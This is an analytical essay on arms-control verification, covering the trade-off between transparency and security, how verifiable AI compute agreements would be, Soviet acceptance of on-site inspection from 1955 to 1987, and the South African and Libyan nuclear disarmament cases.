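Integration is how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and in the civilian economy. When it is high, inspectors are more likely to see unrelated secrets, which lowers the ceiling on how much inspection a state will accept. The table shows what Vaynman and Volpe expect from each combination.

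| | Few uses (niche) | Many uses (integrated) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements that avoid or restrict inspections. Example: warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate. Example: nuclear technology | The "dead zone", where agreements usually fail. Examples: cyber weapons, modern drones |

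Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 weapon technologies. Five spent at least part of their history in the dead zone, and only one of those, biotechnology, was covered by an arms control agreement while there. That agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

Long-range rockets provide the most useful evidence about regime type. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked for inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s both countries were putting their missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets still took off from large, well-known launch sites. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

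Vaynman and Volpe attribute this success mainly to the visible difference between the two kinds of rocket, while Coe and Vaynman attribute it mainly to better satellites. On either account, an agreement became possible without a change in how either country was ruled. The two sides could therefore sometimes do without inspectors, but regime type may still have had an effect, because the Soviet Union still had not accepted them.

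### Where AI compute belongs

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI falls in the dead zone. They reject the idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Nuclear inspectors learn little about a country's other forces, but AI inspectors might need access to algorithms and training data that the country also uses in its weapons and industry.

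This conclusion extends the theory beyond the evidence. The 24 technologies don't include AI, and Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as microprocessors from the data set. Their verdict also mainly concerns AI systems, while an agreement on compute would limit the hardware or how much computing a developer does with it.

Large computing clusters are easier to observe than software. Daley thinks they sit "uneasily between" missile silos, which satellites can see, and biotechnology, where the same equipment can make beer, vaccines or weapons. Nobody can tell from outside whether a chatbot company or an intelligence agency is using a cluster.

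A limit on the size of training runs avoids part of this problem because it applies whatever the model is for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the years between the wars. The great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, so that inspectors would not have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. But that would have sacrificed the vehicles' value to the economy, just as a strict compute limit would sacrifice useful civilian AI.

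Compute looks worse on integration. Daley notes that someone checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support national-security work. Governments could reduce this exposure by separating different uses of compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that armed forces could run their AI on distinct hardware and isolated networks, which would also make military use easier to recognise.

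A data centre that only trains commercial models would be fairly similar to a civilian nuclear plant, because inspectors would need a lot of access but would see few unrelated secrets. A cluster that an army shares with commercial customers would still be in the dead zone, where the access needed for verification would also expose military secrets. Whether compute falls in the dead zone is therefore partly a policy choice, which both democracies and autocracies can make. The choice is much easier to make for new data centres than for existing ones.

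### What a more discreet monitor would change

A monitor that detected cheating without exposing anything else would raise the ceiling for every kind of regime. In the worked example, reducing what B's sites reveal by two thirds would raise B's ceiling from 0.4 to 0.8 and make a deal possible without any change in B's government.

Some proposed tools are meant to verify compliance while revealing little else. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a military data centre could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only brief statements of compliance. The scheme in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would record time-stamped hashes (short codes that can be used to check data without revealing it) of all traffic in and out of a data centre. The operator could later show that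 its declared jobs matched that traffic. If these tools worked, an autocracy would have much less reason to refuse monitoring at declared sites.

A state that is complying with an agreement might still refuse inspectors because monitoring can help a rival spy on it. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that technology which improves monitoring can also improve espionage, so it doesn't always make agreements easier. Daley applies this to AI, arguing that even a series of statements confirming only that a laboratory complied could reveal how often it runs experiments. A rival could also store the data until it had better AI to analyse it, so the inspected state has to consider what the rival might infer years later. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, but concedes that nobody knows whether this can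 be made to work against a hostile government.

Undeclared sites are a bigger problem, because neither the hardware devices nor the fingerprinting scheme covers them, and τ in the inequality has to account for cheating at any site. If inspectors have only a 20 per cent chance of catching a hidden data centre, as in the earlier example, the relevant τ is 0.2, far below the floor of 0.53, however well the devices protect secrets.

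To raise that figure, A would need either better intelligence or access to military bases, tunnels and factories where no device filters what inspectors see. Other secrets kept at those sites would then again limit how high the figure could go, and regime type could still affect how many of those secrets there are.

### False alarms and divided governments

In the model, A sometimes misses cheating but never detects cheating that did not happen. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their main results, but that a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain because A might punish B when B has not cheated. Even a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each round gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one in 20 rounds (1 − 0.95^20). A sensible government would investigate before punishing B, but an investigation usually requires more access, which exposes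 more secrets.

The model also assumes that both states know everything about each other except whether B is trying to arm. A therefore knows exactly how tempted B is to cheat and does not need to infer this from B's regime type, so the model cannot show whether governments read ambiguous evidence differently when it comes from an autocracy.

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, but real governments are often divided. Daley, drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that opponents of a treaty can present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. This political pressure raises the standard that verification must meet, which requires more intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman reply that such disputes are difficult only because the trade-off is severe. If it were mild, both sides could accept as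 much monitoring as their hawks demanded. Their reply seems right about sceptics whom better evidence would satisfy, but less so about people who would oppose any agreement. Such opponents may be able to block ratification in a democracy, while in an autocracy the army or the security services may have a less formal veto.

Treating the state as one actor also ignores the difference between a country's security and its ruler's. The equations include only what B would lose in its dealings with A. A dictator may also worry that inspectors' findings will reach discontented generals or citizens, even if A never uses them. And officials who advise against inspections may be protecting themselves. Before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet leaders concluded that their military's objections were meant more to hide incompetence than to protect the country. A leader who reaches that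 conclusion can accept more monitoring even if the country's weapons and system of government stay the same.

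## The Soviet Union and on-site inspection, 1955 to 1987

In July 1955 Soviet leaders refused to let American aircraft photograph their country. In December 1987 they signed a treaty that let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile factory and X-ray what came out of it. The Communist Party ruled alone throughout, so the case shows how far a closed autocracy can change its policy on inspection without first changing its form of government.

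### Control posts and Open Skies

Soviet leaders were open to some kinds of inspection. On 10 May 1955 they sent the United Nations a disarmament plan, later published as the pamphlet *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955), which promised "strict international control and inspection". International staff would have watched large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, and seen little else. At those sites they could have noticed an army massing for a surprise attack.

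At the Geneva summit that July, President Eisenhower proposed a much broader plan, Open Skies, under which the two countries would exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph them. In *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, Charles Bohlen (1955), the American ambassador in Moscow, described the reaction that evening of Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the flights would only confirm what the two intelligence services already knew in fragments, and that the plan would leave all existing weapons in place.

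Soviet diplomats had made the second objection before. In 1948 their representative at the United Nations, Jacob Malik, said it would be "folly for the USSR to disclose everything" and then watch others invent reasons to drop disarmament. According to the Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*, this position became a rule that inspectors could monitor disarmament but not armament. The rule had some logic, since a state that disclosed its secrets first could end up with no deal in return.

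Khrushchev's son Sergei recalls another motive in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*. He writes that the Americans took the refusal as a sign of something dangerous, when the real secret was that there was nothing to hide. His father feared that the West might be tempted to strike first if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was. Eisenhower had given the elder Khrushchev a brochure of photographs taken from six miles up, clear enough to show a man reading a newspaper, and their quality convinced him to keep the planes out.

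Refusing inspection did not keep American spy planes out of the Soviet Union. U-2s began flying over the country in July 1956, and the one that Soviet forces shot down on 1 May 1960 was on the 24th such mission. Khrushchev was reluctant even to protest, because he thought the Americans would enjoy his helplessness.

Both governments had meanwhile moved a little. A year after Geneva, Eisenhower told the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, that he had accepted ground posts on the assumption that Moscow would accept aerial inspection too. In November 1956 the Soviet government said it would consider aerial photography up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the two alliances in Europe. In 1957 it offered flights over about 2.8 million square miles of Soviet territory in return for flights over a similar area of the United States. The two sides never agreed on terms. In the Antarctic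 Treaty of 1959, however, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection, though of a continent where it had no military secrets. Both the offers and the treaty are hard to reconcile with the idea that a communist state could not tolerate any foreign observation.

### Haggling over the number of inspections

In the summer of 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the experts agreed on a network of 170 control posts that would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But the experts did not settle who would staff the posts, or who would decide when an unexplained tremor justified an inspection.

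The politicians spent the next five years on those two questions. Soviet negotiators wanted host-country staff at the posts and, in effect, a veto over each inspection. They eventually dropped the demand for a veto, and the two sides then argued over how many inspections a year each country would have to accept.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
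| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | A ban that leaves out underground tests | None |

The figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 events a year. Suppose a state hid ten tests among 100 such events and inspectors chose at random. Three inspections would have a 27 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, eight a 58 per cent chance, and 20 a 90 per cent chance. Inspectors would do better in practice by choosing the most suspicious events, so a small quota was more useful than it looked. The Americans had also overestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes. Burr and Montford note that new American data, which seemed to show that this was harder than the experts had thought, later turned out to be wrong.

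By the end of 1962 the two sides were not far apart on the number of inspections, and part of the remaining gap came from a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet deputy minister that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. Wittner's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963* describes how Khrushchev had by then already got the other Soviet leaders to agree to two or three, and felt betrayed when the Americans asked for more. Cousins, a magazine editor who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, brought back a similar account from a Soviet official. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* reports the official as saying that the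 leadership felt "hoodwinked".

Khrushchev therefore had to persuade his colleagues, much as Kennedy had to persuade the Senate, where conservative Republicans wanted an ironclad verification system. Kennedy was privately willing to consider five or six inspections. Khrushchev would not accept more than three, and on 15 July 1963 he withdrew that offer, according to a telegram from the American negotiator Averell Harriman in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. Three weeks later the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty required no inspectors, and underground testing continued.

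### Spies, weakness and bargaining

Soviet leaders' most frequent objection to on-site inspection was that it would allow espionage. Time's *A Bang in Asia* quotes Khrushchev's complaint that "You cannot sneak spies into our bedroom." When Moscow withdrew its offer of inspections in November 1961, it said the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. Khrushchev made the same objection in private, telling the British ambassador that the scientists who favoured inspection worked for governments "seeking to introduce spies into USSR".

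Soviet fears about inspection had some basis. Burr and Montford find that American officials wanted inspection partly because it would open Soviet society to what Eisenhower called "qualified observers". A 1951 CIA report, which Coe and Vaynman cite, expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily from detailed inspection of atomic research, but the United States to gain more from the general information inspectors pick up, because the Soviet system was so closed. Regime type did affect the bargain here, since American inspectors could learn things about the Soviet Union that the Soviets could already learn about the United States from newspapers.

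The evidence that Soviet leaders were hiding weakness comes mostly from later recollections. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which agrees with his son's account of Open Skies. Memoirs are imperfect evidence, but no government would have announced its weakness at the time, and the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range nuclear weapons. The fear of exposing weakness also overlaps with the fear of spying, because spies are most dangerous to a state that has a weakness to hide.

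The way Khrushchev made and then withdrew the offer of inspections shows that he was bargaining. In January 1963 he told Kennedy that "in general, inspection is not necessary" and that he had agreed to two or three solely to reach agreement. He was treating the number as a political concession, which he could withdraw if it didn't lead to a deal. The Soviet fear of spies may still have been real. A few escorted visits to earthquake zones would have revealed far less than flights over the whole country, and Khrushchev could have thought two or three worth the risk and eight too many.

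American analysts also suspected a motive tied to the nature of the regime. A secret 1963 paper for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency listed military risk as the main Soviet concern, especially the risk that inspectors would find targets for a first strike. It listed as a secondary concern the Soviet leadership's "fundamental objection" to any authority on its territory that it did not control. That motive is plausible for a party that tolerated no independent institutions, but the Americans inferred it.

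### Agreements without inspectors

Satellites let both governments set aside the dispute over on-site inspection. President Johnson told Moscow that the United States would place "maximum reliance" on national technical means, such as satellites, and the Arms Control Association thinks this was probably a key factor in the Soviet decision to begin strategic arms talks in 1969. Both sides could count missile silos and submarines by satellite much more reliably than the missiles themselves, so the negotiators capped launchers in the 1972 agreement.

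In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. Soviet leaders had accepted a form of overhead photography, 17 years after rejecting Open Skies. They had little choice, since they could not stop American satellites without starting a confrontation in space, and their own satellites were photographing the United States.

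Khrushchev's successors still kept inspectors away from their main weapons. By this time the Soviet Union was roughly the nuclear equal of the United States, so the weakness that worried Khrushchev cannot fully explain their refusal. They were also under little pressure to agree, because satellites could verify the agreements on offer well enough. Leonid Brezhnev's government could be more flexible when an agreement required inspectors on the ground. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which did not enter into force until 1990, provided for quite intrusive inspections in some circumstances.

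### Foreign instruments and foreign officers, 1986

Mikhail Gorbachev became party leader in March 1985 and stopped Soviet nuclear tests that August. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000 and said that "verification is no problem as far as we are concerned". Soviet leaders had made grand disarmament offers before, so Western governments had reason to wait for something more concrete.

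Scientists arranged monitoring on Soviet soil before the two governments did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's main test site. By that summer American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the Semipalatinsk test site, one of the most sensitive places in the Soviet Union. In 1962 Khrushchev had offered only three stations, all unmanned and outside the areas where most earthquakes occur.

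The stations proved less than they might have, because the Soviet Union conducted no tests in 1986, and when it resumed testing in February 1987 the Americans had to switch their instruments off during the explosions. The Reagan administration, which wanted to keep testing, took no part. The project let Gorbachev demonstrate openness while conceding little, but it also gave the Soviet military some experience with foreign monitors, who did no obvious harm.

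The Stockholm agreement of September 1986 went further by binding the Soviet Union to accept foreign military inspectors on its territory. It covered 35 states in Europe and North America, which had to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection, and the other state had no right to refuse. Inspectors could arrive within 36 hours and stay for 48, travelling by land, air or both. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, and each could keep certain restricted areas closed. American officers carried out the first inspection near Minsk in August 1987.

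Soviet leaders argued over on-site inspection in the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, in August 1986. Coe and Vaynman reconstruct the meeting from later histories. Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation in Stockholm, said inspections would give the Soviet Union useful information about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, head of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would find the Soviet divisions in Europe weak and disorganised and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him, and he then went to discuss inspections with the Americans.

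### The missile treaty and the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Gorbachev and President Reagan signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify the ban, because many of the missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which crews could move at night and hide far more easily than silos.

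American negotiators had begun by demanding inspections "anytime, anywhere", at any place that might be connected with the banned missiles. They could demand this partly because they expected the Soviets to refuse. Coe and Vaynman find that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that it would gain the moral high ground when the Soviets said no. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies had objected to this practice in a 1984 debate over chemical weapons.

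Then the Soviet position changed. In April 1987 Gorbachev said that inspections should cover the missiles left after any reductions, along with factories, test ranges and training centres. His chief negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, complained that the Americans wanted to put inspectors only at the factory gates, while the Soviets would let them inside. Some of these offers were probably bluffs, but internal Soviet papers show that officials were seriously preparing for factory inspections.

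American officials now had to consider what Soviet inspectors might learn in American factories about stealth aircraft, radar and industrial methods. Critics inside the government called "anytime, anywhere" the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have entitled Soviet officers to inspect a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA suggested dropping on-site inspection altogether. The United States withdrew the demand, and Major General William Burns, head of the American arms control agency, later told Congress that such inspections would have put national security "unnecessarily" at risk. Some of the hardest arguments in the last weeks of negotiation were over American sites that the United States wanted to exclude. American governments had for decades presented openness to inspection as a difference between the two systems, but their own openness was first tested when the Soviet Union agreed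 to inspections.

The treaty replaced the original demand with five kinds of inspection, nearly all at places the two sides had declared.

| Inspection | Purpose | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the first declaration of missiles and sites | Once per site, in 1988 |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers | As destruction took place |
| Closeout | Confirm that a site had stopped treaty-related work | Once per site |
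| Short-notice | Return to current and former missile sites | Up to 20 a year for three years, 15 for the next five, 10 for the last five |
| Factory gate | Check what left one plant in each country | Continuously, with up to 30 inspectors |

The most difficult site was the missile plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. It had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had the same first stage and left the factory in similar canisters. Opening every canister would have shown inspectors which missile was inside, but it would also have exposed the SS-25's design. American engineers instead built an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage, where the missiles differed, and showed little else. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant near Salt Lake City that had helped make the American Pershing II.

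Soviet officials continued to worry about what the scanner could show, and later accused the Americans of taking images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed. Both governments also understood that some violations could go undetected. Monitoring the gate at Votkinsk could not reveal a secret factory elsewhere, and without "anytime, anywhere" inspections, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to find one.

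The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and inspections continued until 2001. The Arms Control Association counts 851 inspections, about 60 per cent of them by Americans. Although the obligations were formally equal, American inspectors had 130 sites to visit in the Soviet Union and its successor states, while their counterparts had 31 in the United States and Western Europe.

### Why Soviet leaders changed their minds

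The most obvious explanation is Gorbachev and the ideas he brought into office. Risse-Kappen (1994) argues in *Ideas do not float freely* that neither the balance of power nor a general theory of liberal politics can explain the specific content of the new Soviet policy. Some of it came from Western arms control thinkers who had contacts with Soviet reformers. The Semipalatinsk stations look like a product of these contacts. But scientists from both sides had been meeting since the 1950s, and the reformers gained much influence only once Gorbachev listened to them. So ideas help explain what he did with power, but not why the change came in 1986 rather than a decade earlier.

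Economic strain only partly explains why the Soviet Union accepted inspectors as part of an arms control deal. It made a deal more attractive but did not determine what the leadership would concede to get one. Independent estimates in the late 1980s put Soviet military spending at 15 to 17 per cent of national output, a burden that gave any leader a reason to want arms control. But the economy was already in trouble in 1983, when Yuri Andropov's negotiators walked out of the missile talks.

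The evidence that civilian leaders stopped believing their generals is more direct. Several Soviet agencies concluded that earlier fears of inspection had been exaggerated. Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspection had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman take him to mean weaknesses that threatened officials' careers more than the country's defence. On that reading, inspection even helped Gorbachev, because it gave him a better view of his own armed forces. Shevardnadze was on the winning side of the argument and had reason to belittle his opponents, but what Marshal Akhromeyev reportedly told the Politburo supports him. Akhromeyev spoke of shame, which fits embarrassing weaknesses better than secrets that could lose a war.

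Coe and Vaynman also stress the design of the inspections, which in their model eased the trade-off between transparency and security. The scanner solved a problem that might have prevented the missile treaty. But it can't explain why the Politburo agreed at Stockholm to accept foreign officers among its divisions without any such device. The emphasis on design is also hard to reconcile with Soviet offers to let inspectors inside the factories, unless all of those offers were bluffs. The narrower design probably did more to reassure Washington than Moscow.

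The best explanation seems to combine Gorbachev's arrival with the new judgement about the military. Akhromeyev's argument was much like Khrushchev's in 1955, and an earlier leadership might well have accepted it. Gorbachev's leadership rejected it, partly because a Soviet Union with thousands of long-range warheads could let foreigners see some badly run divisions without inviting a nuclear attack. That military strength had made openness safer for more than a decade before any Soviet leadership took advantage of it.

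### One-party rule and the timing

The Stockholm agreement came two and a half years before the Soviet Union's first competitive national elections, held in March 1989, and the missile treaty came 15 months before them. The Communist Party kept its constitutional monopoly on power until a year after the elections. No voter, opposition party or independent court had forced the leadership to open up, so democracy was not a precondition for accepting intrusive inspection, even of nuclear missile sites.

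One-party rule may even have sped up the Soviet acceptance of on-site inspection. Once a few Politburo members had overruled the General Staff, nobody else could block the decision, whereas Reagan needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate. The same concentration of power had let earlier Soviet leaders refuse inspection for 30 years without having to defend the refusal at home.

The regime had changed somewhat, however. Gorbachev had begun to relax censorship in 1986, and by the time he signed the missile treaty, Soviet newspapers were printing criticism that they could not have printed under Brezhnev. A leader who is opening his society has less to fear from what foreigners might see. Stockholm is the stronger evidence because it came early in this process, but even there we cannot entirely separate the new inspection policy from the wider loosening of the system.

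### What became of US-Russian inspection

The Soviet Union's inspection treaties remained in force after it broke up, in one case for about 28 years. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which Gorbachev signed in July 1991, provided for 12 types of inspection. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over its START obligations. START expired in December 2009. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, the 9M729.

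That left New START, which took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Up to ten inspections could be at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, and up to eight could be at places with only non-deployed systems.

The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors, complaining that sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling to the United States. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation in the treaty and said it was absurd to expect access to Russian nuclear bases while the West was helping Ukraine to attack them. Russia said it would still respect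 the limits on warheads, but American officials could no longer check this through on-site inspections.

Russia in 2023 held multiparty elections, though unfair ones, while the Soviet Union in 1987 held none. Russia had become more autocratic since New START began, which may have made it easier to suspend the treaty in 2023, but the war in Ukraine is enough to explain the suspension, since Putin was refusing inspectors from the United States while it was arming Ukraine. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor treaty, almost three years after Russia suspended it and nearly six years after the last inspection.

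## South Africa, Libya and Kazakhstan open their nuclear programmes

Soviet leaders accepted inspectors while keeping most of their nuclear weapons. South Africa, Libya and Kazakhstan opened their programmes to give them up, and Argentina and Brazil opened theirs to convince each other that neither was building a bomb. These governments ranged from a personal dictatorship to two new democracies. Comparing them is one way to test whether a state has to democratise before it will show foreigners its most secret work.

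### South Africa takes its bombs apart

By the end of 1989 South Africa had six nuclear devices and the uranium core for a seventh. All used a simple "gun-type" design, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium (HEU) into another. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more. South Africa made its HEU in a pilot plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria.

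Stumpf, who headed the state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, writes that South Africa built the bombs in response to Cuban troops in Angola and its isolation over apartheid (Stumpf 1995). The government planned to keep them secret. If an invasion threatened, it would reveal them privately to countries such as the United States, and if no help came, it would test one underground.

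F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon asked officials how to get rid of the weapons. Stumpf says the outside threat had faded by then. Reform at home had also made it worthwhile to join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on their nuclear material.

| Date | Step |
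|---|---|
| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk orders the dismantling in writing |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 16 September 1991 | Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA takes effect |
| November 1991 | The first inspectors arrive |
| 17 to 23 March 1993 | Officials destroy the programme's documents |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament about the bombs |
| 27 April 1994 | South Africa holds its first fully democratic election |

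De Klerk gave the order four years before the Black majority could vote, but Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, writes that his government expected elections and the end of apartheid, and wanted to leave a clear record of what it had done. White leaders may also have preferred not to hand nuclear weapons to their successors, although Stumpf doesn't mention that motive. The expectation of regime change probably contributed to the decision, so South Africa is weaker evidence against the importance of regime type than the dates suggest.

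The same government was also selective about what it opened. It let American personnel destroy much of its missile programme, but no international inspectors verified that its chemical and biological weapons programmes had ended.

### A complete declaration that left out the bombs

The NPT required South Africa to declare its nuclear material, but not to explain where it came from. Its declaration of October 1991 listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium and did not mention weapons. Outside observers quickly guessed what the material had been for.

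In 1992 the inspectors asked to see Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. They found a corrugated metal shed, which officials described as a store and workshop. The shed stood over one of two shafts that South Africa had dug for underground nuclear tests. Inspectors also toured Building 5000 at Pelindaba, where weapons scientists had experimented with chain reactions. Officials described the building as an abandoned general-purpose facility.

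The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence of nuclear testing at Vastrap and no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. South Africa had in fact never held a nuclear test there, and as far as anyone has since established, it had declared all its highly enriched uranium. But the inspectors had visited the weapons programme's test site and left with an innocent explanation for it. An observer who distrusted the apartheid government enough to suspect both a bomb programme and hidden uranium would have been right only about the bomb programme.

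South African officials kept quiet partly because they feared confrontational inspections like those Iraq was facing at the time. Stumpf argues that they had no duty to reveal a programme that had ended before South Africa joined the NPT. That is a fair reading of the treaty, but the officials also gave inspectors misleading descriptions of places the inspectors had asked to see.

### Reconstructing 15 years of uranium production

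After de Klerk's disclosure, the IAEA added weapons specialists to its team and widened its mandate, as von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos recount. South Africa now invited inspectors to go "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", in Stumpf's phrase. The inspectors visited the workshops and storage vaults, and in July 1993 watched engineers fill the test shafts with sand and concrete.

The hardest question was whether South Africa had kept back any HEU. An enrichment plant does not create uranium-235, so what goes in has to come out somewhere:

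uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

Suppose a plant with no losses took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 710 kilograms of uranium-235, and produced 99.7 tonnes of waste. If the waste averaged 0.45 per cent uranium-235, it would contain about 449 kilograms, leaving 261 in the product. At 0.42 per cent, it would contain about 419, leaving 291. An error of 0.03 percentage points in measuring the waste could therefore hide about 30 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the 25 that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

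South Africa's records of its uranium waste were imprecise. Stumpf says that more than 270 cylinders of waste contained far more uranium-235 than all the HEU, but that nobody had measured the amount accurately because the waste was worth so little. When the inspectors first calculated the uranium-235 balance, the two sides did not match.

The inspectors then also worked out how much HEU the plant could have made. The operators supplied records of when each part of the plant had run, how much electricity it had used since 1980, and how much uranium it had lost in chemical reactions. Safeguards rules required states to keep records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors made random checks and looked closely at periods when production had changed, such as the almost two years when an accident in August 1979 had stopped HEU production. Forging the records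 would have been very difficult, because thousands of technical details had to be consistent over 15 years.

Inspectors also audited transfers of highly enriched uranium between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that made most of the bombs. They compared surviving logbooks with the lists of dismantled parts and checked the identification numbers on the pieces that remained.

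*The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993) reports that inspectors considered it "reasonable to conclude" that the highly enriched uranium (HEU) South Africa declared matched what its enrichment plant could have produced. Heinonen (2014), in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, attributes this result to South Africa's disclosure of the weapons programme, which let inspectors count unreported HEU from the weapons. The IAEA attributes it mainly to consultations with plant officials and a second look at the operating records. The IAEA's explanation seems more convincing because its audit found that all the weapons' HEU was already under safeguards when the 1991 agreement took effect.

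Some gaps remained. South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it used in experimental devices, and a discrepancy at a second enrichment plant was unresolved. The government also refused to identify its foreign suppliers or discuss how its forces would have delivered the bombs. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who took part in the inspections for the IAEA, considers those limits reasonable. He is more critical of the early destruction of the weapons and documents, which forced inspectors to rely on indirect evidence. The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

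Inspectors would probably find it harder to reconstruct a data centre's past use than a nuclear programme's, because enrichment leaves waste they can measure years later, while a finished computation may leave only the records its owner chose to keep.

### Libya gives up a programme that was failing

On 19 December 2003, Libya's government announced that it would abandon its nuclear, chemical and longer-range missile programmes. Muammar Gaddafi had ruled the country for 34 years by then, and he stayed in power for almost eight more.

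Libya belonged to the NPT but had violated its safeguards agreement for two decades. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), it had bought about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use, and had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. It also had drawings for a nuclear weapon. But the centrifuge parts it received lacked the rotating ones, none of its test assemblies was complete, and it had enriched no uranium.

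American and British officials disagreed over what had persuaded Gaddafi. Vice President Dick Cheney pointed out that the announcement came days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Martin Indyk, who had led secret talks with Libya in 1999 and 2000, wrote that "Libyan disarmament did not require a war with Iraq". Libya's prime minister, Shukri Ghanem, said that his government had simply studied the country's interests.

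Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, argue that neither force nor diplomacy was enough alone. They divide American policy into three periods. Sanctions and air strikes failed under President Reagan, broader international sanctions had mixed results in the 1990s, and direct talks succeeded between 1999 and 2003. They argue that in the last period the United States combined a credible threat with a believable reward, and asked Gaddafi to change his policies instead of giving up power. They also stress Libya's domestic politics, in which influential people could either block foreign pressure or pass it on to Gaddafi.

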